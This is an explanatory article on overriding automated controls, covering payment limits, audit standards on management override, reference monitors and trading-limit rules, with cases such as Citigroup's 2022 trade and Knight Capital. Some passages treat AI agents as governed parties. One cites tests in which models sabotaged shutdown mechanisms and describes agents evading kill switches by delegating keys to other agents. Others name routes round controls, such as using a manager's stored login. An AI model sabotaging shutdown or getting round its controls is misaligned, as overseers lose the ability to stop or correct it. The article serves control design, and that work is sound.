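# Human override of automated controls: recorded reasons, second reviewers, and controls a machine cannot set aside

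## What is an override, and who is overriding what?

An override is a decision to allow an action, or to change an outcome, against the result of an automated control or decision system. Doctors make such decisions when prescribing software flags a dose, traders when an order trips a price limit, and judges when they depart from a computed risk score. Since 2025, the question of overrides has also come up for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running commands or making payments. Automated controls apply the same rule every time, which makes them useful but also leads to errors, because no rule fits every case. Organisations therefore let people override them, and the design of the override largely determines whether the control still has any effect.

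A company's payment system might block any transfer above €50,000. If an accounts clerk enters a supplier's €80,000 invoice for a machine the company really did order, the system will block the payment as intended, even though it should go through.

### Controls and blocks

The €50,000 limit is a control, meaning a rule, check or mechanism that prevents or detects an unwanted action. The clerk is the governed party, meaning the person, program or AI agent whose actions the control is meant to limit. If the company replaced the clerk with an AI agent that read invoices and prepared transfers, the agent would become the governed party and the limit could stay the same.

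Auditors sort controls by timing. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, calls a control preventive if it stops an unwanted event from happening and detective if it discovers the event afterwards, in time for someone to correct it. The limit is preventive, while an evening check of the day's payments against the invoices would be detective. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first and warns that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how quickly the correction follows.

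In April 2024 Citigroup staff credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error and a third caught it 90 minutes after posting, according to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). The bank said that its detective controls had found the mistake and that its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving. No one tried to withdraw the money, so the episode is evidence only for the claim about detective controls. In 2020 Citigroup wired $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it had meant to pay $7.8 million in interest, and a two-year legal battle followed (Lake, 2025). Staff can reverse a wrong ledger entry within hours, but getting money back from someone else's account is harder, so who may override a control matters most when the control is preventive.

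A preventive control can refuse or it can warn. A hard block is a limit that the governed party cannot override. A soft block is a warning or limit that the governed party may override, usually by an active step such as ticking a box. (EU supervisors draw the same line for share trading, where hard blocks are mandatory and soft ones strongly recommended, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains.)

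The EU's rules on instant euro transfers require both a hard block and a soft block. The hard block is a maximum amount that customers can set for these transfers, and the bank must not execute a transfer above it. The soft block is a warning that the bank must give if the payee's name does not match the account number, but the check may not prevent the customer from authorising the transfer. Both duties have applied to banks in the euro area since 9 October 2025.

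Commercial software offers finer gradations. In FLEXCUBE, a system that banks use to run accounts and payments, the bank assigns one of five settings to each type of exception, as Oracle's *Configuring Overrides* sets out. Applied to the €80,000 invoice, they work like this:

| Setting | What happens to the payment | Kind of block for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | It goes through with no message | None |
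| Override | The clerk sees a warning and may accept it; the bank can add a required authoriser | Soft, unless the bank adds the authoriser |
| Online Authorization | The clerk accepts the warning, then an authoriser must agree | Hard for the clerk alone |
| Dual Authorization | The clerk accepts the warning, then at least two authorisers must agree | Hard for the clerk alone |
| Error | It stops until someone corrects the exception | Hard |

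Whether a block is hard therefore depends on who is trying to get past it. Online Authorization stops a clerk acting alone, but not one with a willing supervisor. A control called a "limit" may not stop even a user acting alone. In the same product, according to Oracle's *Security Management*, a user who enters a payment above the input limit sees a message and can click "OK" to continue. The limit on how much a supervisor may authorise works the same way, so if a bank left both as described, they would serve only as reminders.

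### Four things that are easy to mistake for an override

An override concerns a particular action. When a control flags an €80,000 payment, for example, someone decides that the payment should go ahead anyway, and the control still applies to the next one. Other ways of getting the payment through can look like overrides but are different.

The company might have exempted the machine's supplier from the limit months ago, because its invoices are always large. This is a standing exception, a decision made once, in advance, for a whole class of cases, so nobody has to decide on the day of the payment. The EU payment rules on EUR-Lex, for example, let business customers opt out of the name check when they submit payments in bulk. Standing exceptions are a problem mostly because they outlast the reasons for them. If the supplier changes hands, or a fraudster learns which supplier is exempt,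 no warning appears.

Or someone might raise the limit to €100,000. The invoice then goes through without an override, as does every other payment up to that amount, including those nobody had in mind. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, treats this as a separate power, which lets privileged administrators enable, disable and reconfigure certain security filters under conditions the organisation sets. The separation matters because anyone who can change a hard block's settings can get past it. With instant transfers, for example, the bank must refuse a payment above the customer's own ceiling, but must also let the customer change the ceiling at any time before placing the order. When it refuses a payment, it must explain how to do so. This is sensible for customers protecting their own savings, but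 if the clerk could change the company's limit in the same way, the block would only delay the payment by about a minute.

A bypass avoids the control. The clerk who splits the invoice into two payments of €40,000 does not override the limit, because neither payment triggers it. No warning or request for a reason appears, and the log shows two ordinary payments. A limit on the daily total would catch the split, unlike a limit per transaction, and the EU rules let customers choose either. In computer security, encrypted data can similarly pass through a content filter unread. NIST tells organisations to decrypt such traffic, block it or cut the connection.

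Emergency access is the mechanism most like an override. It is a prepared way to lift a control in a crisis, with an alarm, a time limit and a later review. Suppose a flood has closed the factory, both finance managers are out of reach, and the company must pay for pumps and repairs through the night. Asking for an override on each payment would be impractical, so a duty manager opens a sealed account that can pay above the limit until morning. The permission covers whatever the manager does during that period. NIST's "audited override" is similar. The organisation defines the conditions and roles beforehand, and the system keeps an audit record. NIST gives a threat to human life and an event that endangers critical operations as examples of when it might be used.

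### Overruling a machine, and setting aside one's own control

Even with these removed, the word "override" covers two rather different acts.

Suppose the company asks its bank for a loan to buy the machine, and the bank's scoring model rejects the application. A credit officer finds a signed sales contract in the file that the model could not take into account, and approves the loan. This can look identical on a screen to the clerk clicking past the €50,000 limit, but the officer has overruled a model's decision about somebody else, while the clerk has set aside a control that the clerk is subject to.

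Law and regulation often protect the credit officer's power to override. EU banking rules, as quoted by one bank in a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), allow human judgement to override the inputs or outputs of a bank's rating process. The bank must document when this may happen and who approves it, then track how the overridden loans perform for each person responsible. One ground the EBA gives for an override is information the current model does not account for. Data protection law has a different reason for involving a human, which is fairness to the person affected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This right means little if the human reviewer has no power to change the result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated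 decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

The clerk's case is different because the company set the limit so as not to depend on the clerk's judgement for large sums. A control protects mainly against inattention if the party it governs can switch it off. A clerk who has typed an extra zero and believes the amount is correct will click to confirm it, and a thief with the clerk's password can do the same.

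Sometimes that is enough. In the name check, the customer is spending their own money and may well know something the bank does not, such as that a builder trades under another name. The EU rules leave the decision to the customer and shift much of the risk to them too. Banks must explain how ignoring a warning affects refund rights, and a bank that has carried out the check properly is not liable if a wrong account number sends the money to the wrong account. A soft block is harder to defend when the governed party decides and somebody else bears the loss.

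One system can need both rules at once. Suppose the bank's fraud model holds the €80,000 transfer as suspicious. An analyst at the bank should be able to release it, because fraud models stop many honest payments, but the clerk who entered it should not. A policy that "humans can always override" does not help much here, because the clerk is human too. If an AI agent did the clerk's job, the company would want a manager to be able to reverse the agent's refusal to pay a genuine invoice, but would not want the agent to be able to lift its own limit.

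Job titles do not settle which case applies either. The credit score that determines whether an applicant gets a loan also restrains the credit officer, whose bonus may depend on the volume of lending, so an officer who approves a refused loan is setting aside a control on their own work. The bank that put the question to the EBA seems to have seen this, since it wrote that an independent unit should authorise overrides. A finance director who tells the clerk to ignore the limit is engaging in management override, which is when someone sets aside a control and is senior enough to order others to ignore it. To guard against this, GAO recommends segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one party can both carry out and approve the same action. GAO concedes that segregation cannot absolutely prevent management override, because two people can collude.

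### Four choices in every override

Any mechanism for overriding a control determines who may override it, what they must record, who else must agree, and when the control takes effect again, even if nobody chose these rules deliberately.

In the example company, the clerk may only ask, and a finance manager may release payments of up to €200,000. Banking software supports this kind of arrangement. Finacle, another supplier, lets a bank set an amount above which an online payment goes to a bank administrator for approval before processing. When an override in FLEXCUBE needs online authorisation, the software checks the authoriser's limit, and the authoriser should hold a higher level than the user who entered the transaction. Rank alone is a crude test, though, because the finance manager may outrank the clerk and still know less about whether the machine has arrived.

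The recorded reason is the justification stored with the override, together with who gave it, when, and for what action. For the invoice it might read "machine delivered 3 March, contract attached, price matches order", with the names of the clerk and the manager and the payment's reference number. The same field would also accept a reason as thin as "urgent". In the process that Oracle's *View Errors and Overrides* describes, the person entering a transaction can write remarks before accepting an override. The authoriser sees those remarks next to the warning and can still stop the payment if the reason is bad. Records also show how often overrides happen, which a checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), lists as a possible measure of human oversight, alongside the rate at which reviewers detect errors. If managers release nearly every blocked payment, the limit may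 be too low, or the managers may have stopped reading.

A second reviewer is a person or system, other than the one requesting the override, whose agreement is required. When the clerk makes the request, the finance manager is the second reviewer. But if the manager both enters an invoice and releases it, there is no second reviewer, so the company needs a rule that ties the review to the payment and excludes whoever entered it. For the largest sums it might want two managers. NIST describes dual authorisation as a protection against insiders, suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair are less likely to collude, and tells organisations to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person where public safety needs an immediate response. A delay in getting an €80,000 machine would not endanger the public, so the company can wait for a signature.

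Of the four, the return of the control gets the least attention. If the manager releases one payment, the limit automatically applies again to the next one. If the manager lifts the limit for the afternoon, someone has to remember to restore it, or the system has to do so on a timer. Even a prompt withdrawal of access may not take effect immediately. NIST points out that when an administrator removes a user from a group, the user may keep access to a file until the next attempt to open it. The EU rules on a customer's own transfer ceiling do not provide for an automatic return, so a customer who raises it to buy a car in June may still have the higher ceiling in December. The company can avoid leaving its limit lifted by having the system release one transfer of exactly €80,000 to this supplier's account and cancel the release at close of business if the clerk has not used it.

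## Why must a control be out of reach of what it governs?

The example company lets its clerk ask for a release but not grant one, because a control fails if the person or system it governs can set it aside. Accountants and computer scientists reached this principle in different ways.

### Segregation of duties and management override

Accountants apply this principle through segregation of duties. An employee who both receives customers' cash and keeps the ledger can pocket €500, record a €500 discount, and leave books that balance. If a colleague keeps the ledger instead, the theft leaves a gap between the cash and the records unless the two collude. This works even if the company does not know which employees are dishonest.

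Dividing duties between two employees works less well against someone who can give orders to both. A finance director can tell the cashier to hand over the money and the bookkeeper to record it as a discount. Auditing standards call this management override and treat it as a risk in every company. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US regulator for auditors of listed companies, explains that managers can falsify accounts by overriding controls that otherwise appear to work, and can direct employees to help. An auditor who finds two signatures on each of a hundred payments has therefore learned little about whether the director told both people to sign.

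The international rules reflect the same view. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to treat management override as a fraud risk whatever their own assessment of it, because managers can override controls in unpredictable ways. Unusually, auditors cannot rebut this risk, whereas they may rebut the standard's presumption of fraud risk in how a company records revenue if the case is simple, such as a property company with a single tenant.

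The auditor must then examine journal entries, which are direct entries in the ledger, and ask the staff who process them about anything unusual. ICAEW's *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute to an earlier version of the standard, lists warning signs such as round numbers, unexplained entries after the books have closed, and entries by people who do not normally make them. Auditors must also compare past estimates with what happened later, to see whether management's judgements lean one way, and consider the business reason for large, unusual transactions. These tests do not prevent an override, but they let people who do not report to the finance director look for its traces. IAASB also requires auditors to make their choice of tests somewhat unpredictable, because insiders who know the auditor's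 routine can hide things more easily.

Figures from fraud investigations fit this view but do not prove it. In the *2024 Report to the Nations* from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 32% of frauds occurred because controls were lacking and 19% because someone overrode existing ones. The median loss was $60,000 when employees committed the fraud and $459,000 when owners or executives did. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, which covers 2,402 cases, puts these medians at $50,000 and $475,000. Executives also handle larger sums, so their power over controls cannot explain the whole gap, and the figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered.

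### The reference monitor

Computer scientists came to the principle through a military problem. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it. Existing defences kept outsiders out but did little about authorised users, whose programs could alter the operating system and suspend its security checks. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) traced the weakness to the designers, who had assumed a benign setting in which violations were accidental, and so had built controls that could contain errors but not an attack.

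The remedy was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might use. Each time a program tries to read a file, run another program or use a device, the monitor checks whether the user running it has permission for that kind of use. The permissions form a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the allowed actions in the cells. An outside authority sets the permissions, and the programs subject to them cannot change them.

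Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can defeat it.
- Every access must go through it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

The last requirement had a precedent in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* describes building the security mechanism as an isolated part so that people could scrutinise it.

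Anderson reasoned that if the system exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. Similarly, if a finance director is exempt from a payment limit, the limit is only as reliable as the director.

The Honeywell 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write data. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so some accesses were not checked. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it was too large for anyone to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

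A control with many overrides is also harder to verify, because each exception has to be checked. An auditor can test a €50,000 payment limit with one release procedure in an afternoon. If the company adds forty exempt suppliers, several emergency roles and a settings page, it may no longer be able to tell which payments the limit will stop.

### Bookkeeping rules in software

The Air Force cared mostly about secrecy, while companies worry more about false accounts. An employee who falsifies accounts usually has permission to write to them. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed addressing this problem with rules taken from bookkeeping.

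Clark and Wilson started from what they called the well-formed transaction, which means that people may change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping works similarly, because every payment out of the bank account needs a matching entry elsewhere, and a bookkeeper corrects a mistake with a new entry and leaves the old one legible. They also required segregation of duties. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and whoever draws up the list must divide the steps of a transaction among different people. Only someone with the authority to certify a program may change its entry on the list, and that person may not run the program. In the example company, the administrator who gives the clerk the right to enter payments could not enter any.

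Within months of the publication of Clark and Wilson's paper, specialists met to respond to it at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The paper's formal rules turned out to be narrower than the principle behind them. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duty, while breaking the Clark-Wilson rules. They also described "dynamic" separation of duty, in which what someone may do depends on what they have already done. For example, a manager may release any payment except one they entered. Because a system can break the Clark-Wilson rules and still be sound, an auditor should ask whether the people or systems a control governs can get past it.

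Accountants are now applying the same ideas to AI. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) adapts the 17 principles of a widely used internal-control framework. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the guidance calls for companies to match review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use and to how much the AI's output drives decisions.

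### How much a control stops

A small model shows how much depends on who decides. Let q be the share of bad actions that a control flags, and r the share of those flags that somebody overrides. The control then stops this share of all bad actions:

q(1 − r)

Suppose a control flags 95% of bad payments, so q = 0.95. If the clerk decides and overrides nine flags in ten, r = 0.9 and the control stops 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, or 9.5% of bad payments. If an independent manager decides and wrongly releases one in five, r = 0.2 and the control stops 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, or 76%. These values of r are only illustrations. With the clerk still deciding, reducing overrides would help more than improving detection. Perfect detection would raise the share stopped from 9.5% to just 10%, while cutting r from 0.9 to 0.8 would double it to 19%.

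One reason to expect a high r when the governed party decides is that a clerk who enters a bad payment in good faith already believes it is right. Suppose a fraudster, posing as a supplier, emails the clerk new bank details. The clerk enters them and is warned that the account is new, but confirms because the email led the clerk to expect a new account. The same mistaken belief causes both the error and the decision to dismiss the warning. A manager who has not read the email would have to be fooled separately, and might ring the supplier first. If the clerk is the thief, there is no mistaken belief to correct and r is close to 1.

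A warning can still correct a slip if the clerk reads it. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past warnings on an order far larger than intended. The manager can also lose their advantage by relying on the clerk's note that "the supplier has changed banks, all checked". The manager has then adopted the clerk's belief, and r may rise back towards 0.9.

The override rate, which is easily confused with r, is the share of all flags that people override, including flags on good payments. Suppose a company's staff enter 200 bad payments. The control flags 190 of them and also flags 810 good ones. The clerk overrides nine flags in ten, whether the payment is good or bad, while the manager overrides every flag on a good payment and one in five flags on bad ones.

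| | Clerk decides | Independent manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Good payments released, of 810 flagged | 729 | 810 |
| Bad payments released, of 190 flagged | 171 | 38 |
| Override rate | 90% | 85% |
| Share of all 200 bad payments stopped | 9.5% | 76% |

The override rates are only five percentage points apart, yet the manager stops eight times as many bad payments and delays no good ones. To estimate r, the company would have to investigate a sample of flagged payments to find out which were bad.

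### Indirect ways of setting a control aside

Taking the override button away from the clerk is not enough if the clerk can get the same result in another way.

One way to weaken a control is to edit its settings, for example by raising the limit. In the model, r stays the same and q falls, because the control flags fewer bad payments. Clark and Wilson's rule about who may change the list guards against this, but the people who write the software can also change what it does. Anderson warned that someone building or maintaining a system could plant trap doors, which are hidden ways to suspend its controls. Anderson's study recommended concentrating the security functions in a few modules and having fully vetted staff write them. A company that lets one AI agent both make payments and maintain the payment software goes against that advice.

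Another way is to hold the second reviewer's credentials. If the manager goes on holiday and leaves the clerk a password, the log will record approvals from two people when only one took part. The PCAOB describes employees who forge signatures or falsify electronic approvals on payments, and cautions that auditors rarely authenticate such documents. The problem can be less visible with software, because an agent may run on a computer that also stores the manager's login, and nobody may have noticed that the agent can use it.

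The governed party may also supply the data that the control reads. In another of PCAOB's examples, managers who are falsifying accounts alter shipping documents, so a program that compares invoices with those documents will find that they match. Clark and Wilson required programs to convert outside data into a valid form or reject it, but this does not catch false entries that look plausible. A control is better protected if it uses data that the governed party cannot write. For the €80,000 machine, it could check the clerk's account of events against the warehouse's own delivery record.

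Switching off the log leaves the limit in force, but it removes the evidence that anyone tampered with the settings or borrowed a password. People who expect no later review also have less reason to be careful. To address this, Clark and Wilson proposed a log that programs can add to but not rewrite.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* applies similar reasoning to guidance on AI agents from UC Berkeley, which recommends emergency shutdowns and cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. The article objects that the guidance does not explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive an agent that works around it. An agent could do this without hostile intent if shutdown would obstruct its goal. It may also have passed access keys and tasks to other agents, which keep running after the first one stops. The article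 promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls and reports no tests of them, but its point about delegation still holds.

### The one-way rule

Some changes that a machine makes to its own limits are harmless or even useful. An AI agent should be free to hold a payment when it finds something odd about the invoice, or to lower its own ceiling to €20,000 during a suspected attack. The one-way rule allows a machine to stop itself or tighten a limit, but not to loosen one.

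If the company limits each transfer to L and the agent sets its own limit l, the smaller of the two applies, min(L, l). Even if the agent has a false belief or a fraudster has fed it false invoices, it cannot pay more than L in one transfer. Its mistakes about the limit can only make it pay less than it should.

A workable test of whether a change tightens a control is that every action possible after the change was already possible before it. Lowering a payment limit passes. Raising the score at which a fraud filter holds a payment sounds stricter, but it fails because it lets more payments through. Swapping one approved supplier for another also fails, although the number of suppliers stays the same. Switching off the log passes even though it weakens the company's protection, so the log needs a separate rule.

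Designers also have to decide who can undo a tightening. Suppose an agent has lowered its ceiling from €50,000 to €20,000 because its data looked wrong. A person should restore the ceiling, even though €50,000 is within the company's limit, because the same bad data may later lead the agent to conclude that the danger has passed.

The rule also assumes that doing less is safe. This is usually true of payments, since suppliers can wait a day for their money, but a machine like a ventilator needs a safe state other than off because its patient has to keep breathing. The rule can also be abused, since anyone who can get the payment agent to flag a problem can stop the company's payments.

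### Objections to the principle

Someone must be able to change each control, so putting a control out of reach of what it governs can seem only to move the problem up a level. The manager checks the clerk and the director checks the manager, but nobody checks the person at the top. ICAEW concedes much of this. Its guide calls totally effective controls against management override virtually impossible, and notes that auditors usually report the risk to the very people able to commit the fraud. IAASB accepts that in a small company where one person dominates management, the need for that person's approval can make up for weak controls and reduce fraud by employees, but the same dominance makes management override easier.

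Moving the problem up a level still changes it. The clerk handles payments all day and has a view about each one, while the person who can change the limit may do so twice a year and need not be involved in any particular payment. An outsider can review two changes of settings much more easily than ten thousand transfers. The chain also doesn't have to end with the director, since a board and outside auditors can examine what the director does. An auditor who suspects fraud by management must normally tell the people who oversee management, unless they are all managers themselves. Some risk remains when one person is the owner, the board and the management. Much of the money at stake then belongs to the owner, though lenders and the tax authority can still lose money through false accounts.

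Another objection is that the machine may judge better than its reviewer, in which case the principle makes results worse whenever the reviewer blocks a good action. But a machine's overall record is a poor guide to how often its flagged actions are right. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments and gets 99% of them right, which leaves 100 bad ones. The control flags 95 of the bad payments and 1% of the 9,900 good ones, which is another 99. Of the 194 flagged payments, 49% are bad, so an agent that overrode every flag because of its 99% record would be wrong almost half the time.

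A worse control that flagged 20% of the good payments would raise 1,980 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. That would be a good reason to repair the control, which its owner can do without letting the agent ignore it. The company can also raise the agent's limit as the agent's record improves, and reviewers can read the agent's reasons before they decide. The agent will still sometimes be right when the reviewer is wrong, and a supplier will be paid late. The company accepts these mistakes because, when the decision is made, it cannot reliably tell an agent with better judgement from one that is confidently mistaken.

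Rigid controls can do harm, as when a payment limit delays the purchase of pumps during a flood. An organisation can keep the control out of the clerk's reach but still let a manager release the payment or a duty officer use emergency access. The clerk should not be able to declare an emergency alone, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent. Where someone could die during the wait and no second person is within reach, it is reasonable to let the governed party act and to review the decision afterwards. For those actions the control is a soft block, and the organisation should not rely on it to stop a bad one.

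## How do trading firms decide which limits may be overridden?

Securities trading has some of the most explicit rules about overrides. Algorithms now play a part in most professional trading and can send orders faster than anyone can read them, so a mistake may reach the market before anybody notices. Regulators in Europe and the United States therefore require firms to check orders automatically before sending them. The European rules also set out how a firm may send an order that has failed a check.

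### Letting one blocked order through

The main EU rule is Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which applies to firms that trade with algorithms. Article 15 requires four checks on orders: price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and caps on an order's value, its number of shares, and the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. UK law retains the same text.

Article 15(6) requires a firm to have a procedure for orders that a check has blocked but the firm still wants to send. The firm may use the procedure only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

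Suppose a firm caps single orders at €200 million, and a pension fund asks it to sell €300 million of one company's shares. The trader cannot send the order until someone in risk management confirms that the fund wants to sell that much and the designated person approves the order. The approval covers only that order. If the fund asks to sell another €300 million that afternoon, the cap blocks the new order until it too is confirmed and approved.

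Article 15(6) specifies who may override the control, who else must agree, and when the control takes effect again. It does not mention a recorded reason, although risk staff could hardly verify an exception without one. It also does not define "exceptional". A firm that used the procedure every day would struggle to show that its overrides were exceptional, and would probably need a different cap.

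Article 15(3) requires firms to count how often an algorithmic strategy has run. After a preset number of runs, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is a legal form of the one-way rule, under which a machine may stop itself but only a person may restart it, even if there was good reason to trade so often.

Exchanges also set limits, which trading firms do not control. In the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of the UK financial regulator's handbook, the rule for trading venues requires them to reject an order that breaches a limit. A member firm can ask the venue to authorise a larger order, again only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The €300 million sale might therefore need two exceptions, one from the firm and one from the exchange.

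### When a hard block is really a soft one

Article 15 does not use the terms "hard block" and "soft block". The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, explained how it applies them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing followed a joint review of firms' controls in 2024, which the supervisors began because of a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing indicates how supervisors are likely to read the binding rules, but it is not binding itself, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it.

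According to ESMA, a block is hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. Traders should not be able to get past it directly, by changing its settings, or indirectly, by splitting an order into pieces that each fit under the limit. A clerk who splits an €80,000 invoice into two payments gets around a payment limit in the same way.

Slicing is harder to police in trading because it is also normal practice. A single large order would move the price, so algorithms cut a "parent" order into many small "child" orders. If an algorithm cuts a €300 million parent order into 3,000 child orders of €100,000, every child order passes a €200 million cap. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent. Checking the total also catches an algorithm stuck in a loop that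 keeps selling after it has completed the parent order.

ESMA says in its briefing that traders should not override a hard block, even with a third party's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the settings behind it. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 15(6), which allows a single order through if two parties agree and does not mention reviewing the settings. ESMA cannot mean to forbid single exceptions, because it tells firms in the same briefing to write down their procedures for them. It most likely means that a colleague's approval is not enough, and that risk staff should check whether the limit is right before they let an order past it.

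ESMA wants optional soft blocks to have lower thresholds than hard blocks, so that a warning comes first. The warning should also reach the staff who monitor trading in real time. A trader may override a soft block, preferably through an active input such as re-entering the order's details. Retyping takes longer than clicking "OK", but it gives the trader a second chance to notice a number in the wrong box. It helps less when the trader has misunderstood what the client wants, because they will type the same wrong number again.

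ESMA expects trading, risk management and compliance staff to set hard blocks together and to document the process. A firm may let the trading desk set soft blocks if it trains the traders to do so. For real-time monitoring, RTS 6 requires a second check by people independent of the trader, and ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. ESMA also rules out the IT department because it lacks the power to challenge a trader. By the same reasoning, a limit that the head of a desk can waive is still a soft block for that desk.

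The briefing also covers firms that use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that other software turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of such signals when designing their controls. The hard block can stay the same, because a cap on order value does not depend on how the order was generated.

### Direct and exclusive control in the United States

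Brokers often let customers such as hedge funds send orders through the broker's connection to an exchange, and if a customer cannot pay for its trades, the broker may have to. The US Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, puts these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit.

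Under a narrow exception, a broker may hand over certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better. The broker may not hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule. It paid $12 million to settle the charges (Securities and Exchange Commission [SEC], 2013). The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using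 in 2003, and incoming orders switched it on on 1 August 2012. The function no longer checked whether a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order, so the position grew without anyone overriding a limit. Senior staff watched this happen on a screen that did not display the limits and raised no automatic alerts. Earlier that morning, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The $2 million limit was weaker than a soft block, which someone must at least click past. A running total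 of child orders, which ESMA now expects, would have directly defended against this failure.

### Citigroup's trade of 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London trading firm sent $189 billion of mistaken orders to a selling algorithm, even though the firm had working hard blocks, soft blocks and monitoring desks. Two regulators published detailed accounts: the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

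On a public holiday in Britain, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the bank's exposure from a client's request to sell futures on a world share index. The tool the trader could have used to work out the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a $444 billion basket of 349 stock orders.

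The trader then checked the basket's size in a field that normally multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader saw the 58 million they expected, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct value. In this case a check with missing data did more harm than no check, because it made the wrong order size look right.

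At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One order could trigger several messages. The PRA counts 65 messages about hard blocks, and the rest concerned soft blocks. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and clicked the second without scrolling down, which overrode more than 600 warnings at once.

The warning that should have been most useful came from Citigroup's $100 million soft block on the basket's total value. Because of the missing price data, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the basket's total value). The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it.

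Without needing the trader's cooperation, the hard blocks cancelled every stock order worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then asked the trader to confirm the remaining 291 orders. This one showed their correct total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The notices do not explain why, but the trader had just checked the size elsewhere and found the expected number.

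The orders then went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven of them because of missing data and closed markets. (The FCA press release's figure of $255 billion blocked by controls includes these seven.) The algorithm, designed to spread the selling over the day, began sending small child orders to exchanges in 13 countries. As it did so, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the stock orders, most of which had already been partly filled.

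| Stage | Stock orders | Value | Could the trader override the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | 349 | $444bn | |
| Flagged only by soft blocks, and released | 291 | $196bn | Yes, with one click |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn | No |
| Refused by CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn | No |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during selling | 242 | $163bn | No, but a monitoring desk could |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn | |

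At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen for another reason and saw a large and growing short position where they expected a long one. They found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at about $100 million a minute. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

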